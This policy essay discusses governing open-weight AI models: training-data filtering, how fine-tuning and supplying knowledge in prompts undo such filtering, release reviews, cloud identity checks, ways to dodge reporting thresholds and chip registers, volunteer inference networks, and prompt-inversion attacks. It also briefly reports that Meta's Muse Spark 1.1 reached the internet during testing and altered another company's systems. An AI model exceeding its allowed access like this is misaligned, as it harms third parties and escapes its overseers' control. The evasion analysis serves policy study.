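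The researchers tested whether the knowledge would return by training the models further on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it throughout 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards had withstood. They also kept their protection after further training on unrelated encyclopaedia text, while a safeguard added after training quickly stopped working. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to undo the protection by accident.

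O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this resistance, though large compared with that of other methods, is small in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. The researchers think good data would be harder to obtain than computing power, and note that the original set of 24,453 documents and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. That cost would deter most individuals but is less likely to deter a well-funded group, which could also publish its altered model for everyone else.

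The models were also very small. By the formula given earlier, each took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, less than 1/400 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the other biology it has learned. O'Brien and colleagues leave the effect of size to future research.

The most important weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When they supplied the matching summary with each question, the filtered models performed well. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, made the models worse at using the summaries. But no combination of safeguards tested withstood both further training and text supplied in the prompt.

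O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the information could read it without a model. This is a fair point when one passage answers the question, but it is weaker for a novice who has found many technical papers and needs a model to explain them. Models can also now read much more at once. Kimi K3.1 Pro accepts a million tokens, the length of several long books.

Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. Other researchers who removed toxic writing from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise facts that appear in only a few documents, but not general tendencies. If so, it could help against biological weapons but would do little about harassment or personalised fraud, which require only ordinary writing.

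### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is a harder case than biology because it relies on both specialised knowledge and ordinary programming skill. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the practice tasks on which the model learns by trial and error, but tried to keep the model's general coding skills.

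Moonshot then compared two versions on its own test, which requires a model to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Many of the skills a model uses to repair code probably also help it attack code.

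The cuts also came late in training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the beginning. Moonshot AI describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training added, so removing material from the added training would not erase what K3 had already learned. Moonshot's comparison also covers only the versions it trained itself, so it does not show how easily someone else could restore the missing skill.

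The practical benefit was probably smaller than the 9.5-point fall, because an attacker can use a higher-scoring open model instead. Constantin reports that, by Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. Releasing the uncut Kimi would have raised the best score among these open models by about five points, which is roughly the increase the cuts prevented.

Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, the standard is rather lenient. It would allow an open model to hack as well as the best closed one, even though the closed model's host can block requests and ban users. Still, Moonshot gave up some performance on a test where a high score might have attracted customers, and it published the size of the loss. O'Brien and colleagues had found in 2025 that developers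 who mentioned filtering did not explain precisely what they removed or how well it worked.

### Testing a model as an attacker would use it

A developer can estimate the worst use of a model by attacking it before release. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss by training versions of it for misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says OpenAI reported that these versions stayed below the company's thresholds for high capability. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test.

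This is a much better basis for a release decision than checking whether the finished model refuses harmful requests. But the result depends on how hard the testers try. Such tests can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as what the testers achieved, as O'Brien and colleagues say of their own attacks. OpenAI also chose the thresholds and decided whether the model had passed.

Earlier studies of tampering used such different attacks and measures that it was hard to tell which defence was best. *TamperBench* (2026) makes comparison easier by testing 21 open-weight models, some with special defences, against the same nine kinds of tampering. It does not establish how long a defence would last against someone with more money or a new method. In their November 2026 framework, Concordia AI and Z.ai still listed resistance to tampering among the central unsolved problems, and warned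 that tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are.

### Who makes the decision

The developer usually decides whether to publish a model's weights. The framework suggests sorting models into three zones. A developer would publish a green model in full, restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and suspend the release of a red one. The assessment should also cover altered versions of the model, and the limits should be stricter than for a hosted model because the developer will have fewer ways to correct a mistake.

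The framework also recommends comparing a model with what is already available. A model that surpasses the best closed models would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while a much weaker one would need only light checks. This would avoid burdening harmless releases, but each release raises the baseline and makes the next one look less significant. Because small increases in risk can add up, the framework recommends that developers review the trend periodically. A company that wants to publish its model may not be the best judge of when the total risk has become too high.

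*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers who publish weights should accept building in safeguards as part of openness. Some may do this voluntarily, as Moonshot did, but a developer that refuses can publish anyway unless a government intervenes.

Governments can also test a model between its announcement and the publication of its weights. The British and American testing institutes released their findings on Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot had promised to publish the model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 was well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If the result had been worse, four days would have been enough time to warn defenders but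 far too little to retrain the model.

China may soon have legal power over the release of model weights. Baptista reports that in October China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. A general model such as Kimi can help with both tasks, so the effect on open weights will depend on whether officials decide that the rules cover such models.

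### The American review and its exemption

In summer 2026, the United States set up a voluntary safety review for the most capable new models. The news site Forkast traces the review to Executive Order 14409, which set a deadline of August 1. On August 5, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that American companies' open-weight models were exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the rules. MacCarthy understood the exemption to cover Chinese open models too, and attributed it partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group.

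Supporters of an exemption can argue that a review would achieve little. If officials approve a model because it refuses dangerous requests, an attacker can remove the refusals the next day. A review could also slow companies that already struggle to raise money because they give away their main product. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, agrees with opponents of a ban that abandoning open models would leave the world relying on Chinese ones, which may be more dangerous. Hedlin thinks open models will probably need separate safety rules.

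MacCarthy objects that a model can cause harm in ordinary use, without anyone removing its safeguards. During a security test, an outside tester's configuration error let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in testing that version less rigorously just because the public will be able to download it.

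MacCarthy also notes that people can remove the safeguards of closed models, for example through fine-tuning services that some companies sell. This argument is weaker because the host can still close the account of anyone it catches.

The case against the exemption is stronger overall. The claim that a review is pointless applies to tests of a model's refusals, but not to tests of what altered versions can do, which OpenAI has shown a developer can run before publication. Hedlin's argument supports a different review for open models rather than an exemption. Mistakes about hosted models are also easier to correct, so it makes little sense to review only those.

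A voluntary review would still depend on developers' cooperation. MacCarthy calls the American one voluntary in name only, since companies that refuse might face export controls or other penalties. Hedlin instead suggests that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. This would give them a reason to accept testing before release, but it would not influence foreign developers ineligible for the money.

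### How much time a delay buys

If one developer delays publication, the public has to wait only until another developer publishes an equally capable model. If the first developer waits *d* months and its closest open rival is *g* months behind, public access is delayed by *d* or *g* months, whichever is shorter. Withholding the model forever therefore delays access by at most *g* months.

Raschka's figures give a rough value for *g*. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier at its release on November 4, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind in December. If Amazon had stayed the same distance behind the frontier, it would have reached Kimi's level about 113 days after November 4, in late February 2027. The table assumes no other open developer was closer.

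| Decision about Kimi K3.1 Pro | Extra wait for the public |
|---|---|
| Moonshot alone waits one month | One month |
| Moonshot alone waits six months | About 113 days |
| Moonshot never publishes | About 113 days |
| Moonshot and Amazon both wait six months | Six months |

The assumption overstates the benefit of delay, because several Chinese companies publish strong models. For hacking, the extra wait might have been close to zero, since DeepSeek's open model already scored higher than the released Kimi on Moonshot's test.

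A delay of a few months can still help if defenders use the time. Software companies could use a hosted version of the model to search their own code for vulnerabilities and ship fixes before attackers have the weights. AISI treats the existing lag as this kind of advance notice. The same delay would help less against biological weapons, because improving DNA order screening or developing vaccines usually takes much longer.

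Developers could gain more time by delaying together. If every open developer waited three months to release each finished model, a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability would grow to seven to ten months and stay there. But each developer would be strongly tempted to break the agreement, because doing so would give it the best open model on the market. Hedlin argues that an agreement between the United States and China would be easier if both had leading open models, because each government would be asking its own companies to make a similar sacrifice.

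## Can identity checks on cloud customers and hardware buyers show who runs a model?

Identity checks can show who rented or bought a powerful machine, but not which model they ran on it or why. They matter most for the largest open-weight models, which individuals normally run on rented servers. Cloud companies can therefore still deal with many of these users after the weights are public, when the developer no longer can.

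### What a know-your-customer rule would require

Banks must verify who their customers are, find out who really owns a company that opens an account, and report suspicious activity to the government. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud companies whose customers use very large amounts of AI computing.

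Under Egan and Heim's proposal, a customer would provide proof of incorporation, a general description of the work, and the home address, nationality and identity number of anyone who controlled the business or owned at least a quarter of it. The cloud company would check these details against government registers, watch for use that did not fit the description, and report high-risk customers. It already bills by the chip-hour, so it could estimate each customer's total computation without looking at their data. Egan and Heim preferred controls on chip rentals to controls on chip sales because a cloud company can cut off a renter at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip.

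They suggested applying the rules to customers who used about as much computation as it took to train GPT-4, which would have affected only a handful of projects. They left inference out, and the scheme would not have affected most self-hosters. They accepted that it would miss smaller models that already raised concerns about weapons and hacking.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for a cloud company. As a securer, it protects its data centres and its customers' models from theft. As a record-keeper, it stores details of customers and their use of its machines. As a verifier, it checks who customers are and whether their work matches what they declared. As an enforcer, it restricts or cuts off customers who break the rules.

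Security against theft matters little when anyone can download the weights. Record-keeping and closing accounts are more useful, and Heim and colleagues rate both as highly feasible because cloud companies already do them. They think rigorous identity checks are probably feasible too. But they conclude that a cloud company cannot currently block a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data.

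Experience with banks suggests that such rules work only if governments enforce them. Egan and Heim report that American banks mostly ignored a duty to report large cash transactions until 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reports then rose sharply, but so did evasion by customers who split transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice called "structuring". Compliance with financial-crime rules cost American institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Checking a few very large cloud customers would cost far less, but the savings would shrink if the rules covered everyone who rents a chip.

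### What American law requires so far

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for "infrastructure as a service", the rental of computers on which customers run their own software. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains that American providers and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and report the training of large AI models. The department could also exempt some providers and restrict access by customers from particular countries.

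The proposal, as quoted in the National Law Review, would require cloud companies to report foreigners who trained large models "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". A foreigner who rented a server only to run a finished model would have to prove their identity, but the company would not have to report them. An American would not have to go through the full identity check once the company had established that they were American.

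i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal covered an incoherent range of services, gave too little guidance on what counted as an adequate check, and ignored how little some providers can learn about their customers. The last objection seems strongest for resold services, where the owner of a server may know the reseller but not the person using it. Commerce does not seem to have taken the rule further. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted.

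Congress has focused on China's use of American chips through the cloud. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The act would let the Commerce Department require a licence when a foreigner's use of controlled technology over a network could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported at the end of July that the Senate had not voted on it. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* warns that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

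A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), but it would not help a company that suspected an American fraudster.

The Commerce Department acted without either bill. Since November 19, 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,840, so the limit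 is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

This rule gives data centres a strong reason to find out where their business customers are based. But it does not cover private individuals, and 760 H100s could hold almost 40 compressed copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on closed model weights.

### What a cloud company can see

The table shows what a cloud company would normally know when someone rents a bare machine, a server on which the customer installs all the software. It is based mainly on the interviews and privacy policies that Heim and colleagues examined.

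| Information | Does the company have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details and internet address | Yes | Often, with false or stolen details |
| Type and number of chips, and hours rented | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and amount of network traffic | Usually | Partly, probably at some cost in speed |
| How busy the chips and their memory are | Sometimes | Partly, probably at some cost in speed |
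| Prompts, answers, code and weights | Normally not | The company does not look |

Network traffic may provide the best clue to which model a customer is running. A cloud provider could notice a new customer downloading 1,500 gigabytes from Hugging Face and guess that the files were Kimi's weights. The customer could avoid this by copying the weights from private storage under another name. The download also would not reveal what the customer planned to ask the model.

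Confidential computing reduces what a cloud company can find out about a customer's work. The processor keeps the customer's data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area that the company's staff cannot read. On an ordinary server, privacy depends largely on the company's promise not to look, and a company that received a court order might be able to inspect the machine. Egan and Heim note that some providers design confidential services so that they technically cannot inspect the customer's data. The company would still know the customer's account details, hours of use and number of chips, and could switch the server off.

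The same technology could help a customer prove what software a chip is running. The chip can produce a signed statement of this, called an attestation, without revealing the data. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that governments could use attestations to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use, though they doubt that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state. A company under inspection might welcome this check, but a fraudster would have no reason to volunteer for it.

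### Can outside signs identify the work?

A cloud company can probably distinguish training from inference when the job is large. Training a frontier model keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy. The chips regularly exchange data with each other but have little contact with the internet. Inference for the public responds to users' requests, so the load tends to rise and fall during the day. Heim and colleagues think companies could use such patterns to check what large customers declare.

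In one study, software distinguished AI jobs of ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Other researchers achieved similar accuracy on scientific computing jobs, in some cases using only the power draw. But the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers vary much more. Even a 5% error rate could be too high, because a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of 100,000 innocent customers would produce 5,000 false alarms.

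Two model designs are also much easier to tell apart than two models of the same design. A copy of Kimi trained not to refuse requests has as many weights as the original and does the same arithmetic for each token. Power measurements could not reliably distinguish the two, or distinguish a question about vaccines from one about weapons.

Scher and Thiergart expect classification to be difficult when a state is trying to disguise its work. They see promise in an alternative, which is to limit the data that can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips. The connection would be fast enough for prompts and answers but too slow for efficient training across several groups. This could help enforce a treaty on training, but by design it would still allow inference. They write that inspectors would need to know about all inference to monitor it, and that one promising approach is to stop the weights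 from leaving a guarded data centre. That approach cannot work for a model whose weights have been published.

### Testing a reporting line

Ansari points out that know-your-customer (KYC) checks suit training because a few large, identifiable customers commit to long jobs, whereas inference consists of many small, often automated requests. Suppose a law required cloud companies to report anyone who uses more than 10,000 GPU-hours in a month. One AI chip running for an hour counts as one GPU-hour, so a customer could run almost 14 chips all month without exceeding the threshold. The table applies this threshold to several uses, with the earlier hardware estimates for attacks and agents.

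| Use | GPU-hours | Reported? |
|---|---|---|
| One person renting eight chips for a four-hour evening | 32 | No |
| The text used by the heaviest AI user in the biology trial | About 44 | No |
| One attempt to hack each of 30 networks | About 960 | No |
| An eight-chip server running all month | 5,760 | No |
| 100 agents running all month | 5,760 to 23,000 | Perhaps |
| 10,000 agents running all month | 158,000 to 1.8 million | Yes |

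The person who rented a server for an evening used 0.3% of the reporting limit. A limit low enough to include them would also include students doing coursework and companies trying out a new model. The operator of 10,000 agents would exceed the current limit within two days, even by the lower estimate. Many honest businesses would also exceed it within a month, since two eight-chip servers running continuously use 11,520 GPU-hours in 30 days.

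A compute threshold designed for training would also miss the operator. GPT-4's training took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or about six million hours on an H100 at full speed. The 10,000 agents would use less compute than that in a month, even on newer chips that are more than twice as fast.

The operator could also structure the work, as bank customers did, by spreading it over 16 to 180 accounts to keep each one under 10,000 GPU-hours. Egan and Heim want cloud companies to share information so they can recognise one customer behind several accounts. This might expose a careless operator but would be less effective against one who used different shell companies with plausible owners.

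Even after a correct report, the cloud company would have only a name and a large bill. If it asked what the agents were doing, the operator could say they handled customer service, and the company could not disprove this from its billing records.

Identity records are more useful after a crime. If a company has logged the internet address of a machine that attacked it, investigators can ask the cloud company who was renting that machine at the time. This can work even if the machine was rented for a single evening, and it doesn't require a reporting threshold. It would not help when someone has used a model for advice on a weapon, because the answers may leave no trace leading back to the server. For harms that do leave a trace, keeping a verified name for each renter of a powerful server seems more useful than reporting heavy users. It also intrudes less on privacy if investigators can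 see the record only when they have a reason.

### Registers for hardware that people own

A government that wants similar records for privately owned machines could require owners to register them. The 2023 American executive order on AI required reports of clusters (groups of linked computers) capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, the speed of about 100,000 H100s. That order ended in January 2025. A treaty that Scher and other researchers proposed later that year would set the threshold at 16 H100s, about 6,300 times lower, and ban training above 10^24 FLOP.

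*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer who evades such a treaty by training one model on many small clusters connected by ordinary broadband. Two clusters of 16 H100s, costing $1.6 million, were enough to exceed the treaty's training limit within two years. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP took 34 clusters and about $31 million. The simulation extrapolates from much smaller experiments, so the costs are uncertain, especially for the EU threshold.

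The treaty's registration threshold measures only computing speed, and Rahman shows how a developer could exploit this. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips are slightly slower than 16 H100s, so they stay off the register, but they have 4,000 gigabytes of memory rather than 1,280 and can hold a much larger model. Rahman recommends registering any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory, although one passage in the paper gives the memory threshold as 4,000 gigabytes. Rahman estimates that a threshold of 1,280 gigabytes would reduce the largest model an unregistered cluster could train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion, and would raise the cost of secretly reaching 10^25 FLOP by about half.

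Memory matters even more for inference, because a machine needs room for all the weights even if it serves only one person. Generating 71 tokens a second with Amazon's Ergo would use less than 1% of one H100's peak computing speed, but the model's compressed weights would fill most of the memory of eight H100s.

The compressed weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro would just fit on 19 A100s. Together these chips are only about as fast as six H100s, so their owner would not have to register under the proposed treaty. If the treaty also set a memory threshold of 1,280 gigabytes, the owner would have to register. At the prices Rahman uses, the chips and their servers would cost about $220,000, which a small company could afford.

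However, Ergo would stay under both lines, and it was only about three months behind Kimi in December. Kimi's owner could also compress the weights further, to three bits each, which would shrink them to about 1,125 gigabytes but probably make the answers worse. Someone might also try to split a model between unregistered machines. A lower memory line would cover Ergo, but it would also cover the ordinary eight-chip servers that Rahman left out to spare researchers and small businesses. Gaming cards would still be exempt, because the proposed line counts only the high-bandwidth memory found in data-centre chips.

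Registers also depend on owners being honest. Rahman therefore recommends tracking chips from sale to disposal, with location checks where the hardware allows them, and paying whistleblowers. Both should work well against a private group running hundreds of sites, because it must buy many chips and employ many people. Someone with one server in a back room may have no employees to report them and could have bought the chips second-hand. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centres, since only a few companies make the chips. But they consider excluding both sites with few AI chips and chips of other kinds, which would leave out most self-hosters.

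Existing limits on chip sales mostly depend on the buyer's country. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the November rule requires licences for five more countries, which Morrison Foerster lists as Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. A broader draft would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere, but Commerce withdrew it in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Neither measure limits what someone in the United States can buy.

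Identity checks are reasonable for buyers of data-centre chips, but for gaming cards they would create a list of millions of people, most of whom bought the card to play games. Limiting each person to one card would not help, since one card is enough to run a small model.

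## Can volunteers' computers together run a model too large for any one of them?

People who each own one gaming card can link their machines over the internet and run a model that none of them could run alone, but it runs slowly. In 2022, researchers ran a model of 176 billion parameters this way on 14 servers in Europe and North America, and it produced a little under one token a second. Such a network could let someone use a very large model without a cloud account or a purchase that a seller would notice.

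People use the words "distributed" and "decentralised" for three quite different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who owns the machines | What each machine holds | Whom a regulator could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner's linked machines, such as a stack of Macs | The user | Part of a model | Only the owner |
| An open volunteer network, such as Petals | Unpaid strangers | Part of a model | The software's developers, whoever introduces newcomers, and the hosts |
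| A paid marketplace, such as BeeNet | Strangers who earn money or credits | Usually a whole small model | The hosts, and the companies that assign jobs and handle payment |

### How Petals works

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer needs only the output of the one before it. One computer can therefore hold the first few layers, a second the next few, and so on. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) presents an open network built this way. A volunteer's machine, called a server, holds several consecutive layers. The user's machine, called the client, holds only the small part of the model that turns tokens into lists of numbers and back, and needs no graphics card.

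Each server lists the layers it holds in a directory that the members store among themselves. The client measures the delay to nearby servers and chooses the chain of servers that should be fastest. It sends its numbers to the first server, which runs its layers and passes the result, a few kilobytes, to the next. The last server returns its output to the client, which picks a token and repeats the process for the next one.

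Volunteers may switch off their computers at any moment. Each server stores its work on earlier tokens, which is lost when the server goes offline, so the client keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each stage. If a server fails, the client finds another with the same layers and sends it the copy. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues tested this on a small model in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023). When 1% of transmissions failed, their method processed 3.4 tokens a second, compared with 0.18 for a system that started again after each failure.

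They also measured larger models. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, ran on three old data-centre cards. It produced 2.3 tokens a second when network delay was negligible and 1.6 when a round trip between machines took 100 milliseconds. The 14 servers in Europe and North America, which belonged to individuals and university laboratories, ran the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM at 0.83 tokens a second. That was several times faster than one card could run it by fetching the weights from ordinary memory. But BLOOM is much weaker than small models that now fit on a single gaming card.

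### Why distance limits the speed

Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference*, give a simple formula for the delay:

time per token = *t*₀ + (*N* − 1) × *t*₁

Here *t*₀ is the computing time, *N* the number of machines and *t*₁ the delay between one machine and the next. With ten machines and 50 milliseconds between each, the nine links take 450 milliseconds. The last machine must also send its result back to the first before work on the next token can start, which brings the total delay to half a second. One stream of text is therefore limited to two tokens a second, however fast the cards are, and an answer of 10,000 tokens would take at least 83 minutes. Distance slows training less, as in Rahman's simulation of hidden clusters, because the machines can work for longer between exchanges.

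Real networks are slower than this limit. Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM on ten gaming cards with the same 100-millisecond round-trip delay while ten people used it at once. Each person got about one token every three seconds.

The next table applies the same 50-millisecond delay to current open models, assuming compressed weights and one 32-gigabyte gaming card per machine. It leaves out computing time and the memory needed for the text itself, so the real figures would be worse.

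| Model | Cards needed | Delay per token | 10,000 tokens, one at a time | 10,000 tokens, four per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B-A17B | 7 | 0.35 seconds | 58 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Ergo | 18 | 0.9 seconds | 2.5 hours | 38 minutes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 47 | 2.35 seconds | 6.5 hours | 1.6 hours |

The last column shows the effect of drafting, or speculative decoding. A small model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one trip. In tests by Song and colleagues, one model accepted three to four tokens per trip on average, and the system ran about 2.5 times as fast. However, the tests used models of only 8 billion parameters and data-centre connections about a thousand times faster than a good home line.

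On slower links, sending all the guesses can take more time than drafting saves. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a system that extends Petals, handling 32 requests at once. Drafting raised speed by 12.5% on a data-centre network, made almost no difference at 500 megabits a second and reduced speed by a fifth at 250. A lone user sends far less data than 32 do, so drafting should still help someone at home.

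Batching requests increases a network's total output more than it speeds up any one request. Using three cards in California, New Jersey and Canada, Chen and colleagues ran a 30-billion-parameter model at 108 tokens a second across 32 requests, or 3.4 tokens a second for each. Batching would therefore help someone writing thousands of posts but not someone waiting for one answer.

Mixture-of-experts designs reduce the computation but leave most of the delay. Ergo uses only a twentieth of its parameters for each token, so 18 cards that each read a terabyte a second would take about 27 milliseconds in total to process one, but the network would add 900 milliseconds. The chain of machines is no shorter, because all the experts still have to be held in memory. Putting different experts on different machines would be slower still, because the data would have to cross the network at almost every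 layer.

### Networks in 2025 and 2026

Research since Petals has mostly improved the scheduling. Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the company Gradient, describe *Parallax*, a system that assigns layers according to each card's speed and memory and chooses a new chain for each request. They report up to 3.6 times the throughput of an earlier system. They call their machines volunteer nodes, but they tested the system on seven gaming cards in data centres with an average delay of 10 milliseconds, much shorter than most volunteers could offer.

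Their model, Qwen3-32B, and the 30-billion-parameter model in the three-site test by Chen and colleagues would also each fit on a single gaming card if compressed to four bits per weight. These experiments are good evidence that software can divide a model among distant machines, but weak evidence that volunteers could run Ergo or Kimi at a useful speed. Hobbyists continue to develop such software, and at least one project for pooling strangers' computers was active in September 2026, though at an early stage.

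Linking one person's machines works much better. *Prima.cpp* (2025) reports running a 70-billion-parameter model on ordinary home devices over Wi-Fi at about 1.5 tokens a second. Geerling (2025), in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, tested four Macs that cost just under $40,000 and were lent by Apple. Fast cables let the Macs share their memory through the free program exo. They ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters (32 billion of them active), fast enough for comfortable conversation, at 28.3 tokens a second according to AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost*.

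Paid marketplaces usually avoid splitting models. In 2025, the company Prime Intellect used outsiders' cards to generate practice answers for training its model INTELLECT-2, but each contributor ran the whole 32-billion-parameter model. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, likewise propose starting with models that fit on one consumer card. Their working example, BeeNet, pays in internal credits rather than cryptocurrency. All 31 of their test requests succeeded, but every reply carried the same hardware label, so the test did not show whether any independent owner had taken part.

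Owners also have little financial incentive to contribute. At BeeNet's prices, an owner earns $0.056 per million tokens, but Lin and Zhang estimate that the electricity costs $0.078 if the card serves one request at a time. The owner profits only if the network can keep the card busy with several requests at once. Petals pays owners nothing, and people can use it without contributing a machine, so it depends on generosity.

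### What strangers in the chain can learn and change

Borzunov and colleagues warned in 2022 that whoever hosts the first layers can recover the user's prompt. Later hosts can often do it too. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, divided a 65-billion-parameter model among four participants and let the last one try to reconstruct the prompt from the numbers it received. It recovered 88.4% of the tokens in a set of customer reviews. Adding random noise to the numbers reduced this only to 79.5%, and the defences they tried either damaged the answers badly or used too many resources.

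This is bad for honest users, but it makes volunteer networks risky for criminals too, because police could join as hosts. If investigators ran 5% of the servers and clients chose at random, a chain of ten would include at least one of theirs 40% of the time. For Kimi's 47 machines, the chance would be 91%. Since Petals prefers fast servers, well-equipped investigators might see even more traffic. But Qu and colleagues tested only models of 65 to 70 billion parameters, and recovering prompts from the middle of a much larger model may be harder.

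A dishonest host can also return wrong results, either to sabotage someone or to earn money without doing the work. Checking an answer costs about as much as producing it. Lin and Zhang therefore propose to check very few answers and hold back each payment for seven days. A worker caught cheating loses everything held back, so cheating does not pay if

chance of an audit × chance that it detects the cheating × earnings held back ≥ gain from cheating.

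A worker who completes 2,000 jobs a day has 14,000 payments at stake. Under the scheme's assumptions, one audit about every three days would be enough to deter cheating. The scheme fails if audits accuse honest workers too often, which in the example is more than about 0.9% of the time. False accusations could arise because different graphics cards can give slightly different answers to the same prompt. The scheme also assumes that a worker gains no more by cheating than the price of the job, but someone who can sell a stolen prompt or insert a flaw into a customer's code may gain far more.

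### Whom a regulator could reach

A paid marketplace gives a regulator the most ways to intervene, and Ansari counts marketplaces among the settings where controls on inference could apply. In Lin and Zhang's design, a "gateway" assigns the jobs and a "settler" releases payment. One operator can hold both roles at first, and a government could order it to drop a model, identify customers or keep records. But Lin and Zhang intend to hand these roles over in stages until the network could survive the loss of any single operator, so regulators will find it easier to act before then.

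Volunteer networks have fewer such points. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, a 2025 paper that considers making cloud companies track inference, predicts that advances in distributed computing will make such controls less effective than today's controls on large training runs. A newcomer to Petals still needs the address of at least one existing member, and a public web page shows which servers are online. Blocking the usual addresses would deter casual users, but members could post new ones on any forum. Deleting the developers' code from its official page would not remove existing copies.

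The law on individual hosts is unsettled. EU law protects people who pass on others' data only if they do not modify it, but a Petals host modifies the data by design. Liability for helping with a crime normally requires some knowledge of it, which a host who runs a few middle layers would rarely have. But in 2014 an Austrian court convicted a man who ran relays for the anonymity network Tor, after someone had sent images of child abuse through one of them. A few such cases might deter many volunteers.

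Gomes proposes that commercial distributors of open weights bear proportionate liability for foreseeable harm. Gomes bases the proposal on the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which can make businesses liable for defective software even if they were not at fault. A similar rule could cover the operator of a paid marketplace, but it would be a poor fit for a student who lends a graphics card for free.

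### What happened to file-sharing networks

Courts closed file-sharing services most easily when a company ran something essential. Napster kept a central index of its users' music and shut down in July 2001 after American courts ruled against it. Grokster and LimeWire had no such index, but companies promoted the software and made money from it, and court cases ended the services in 2005 and 2010. BitTorrent was harder to stop because it is an open method that many programs use. Swedish police raided the Pirate Bay, the best-known site for finding BitTorrent files, in 2006, but the site was back within days and survived the conviction of its founders in 2009.

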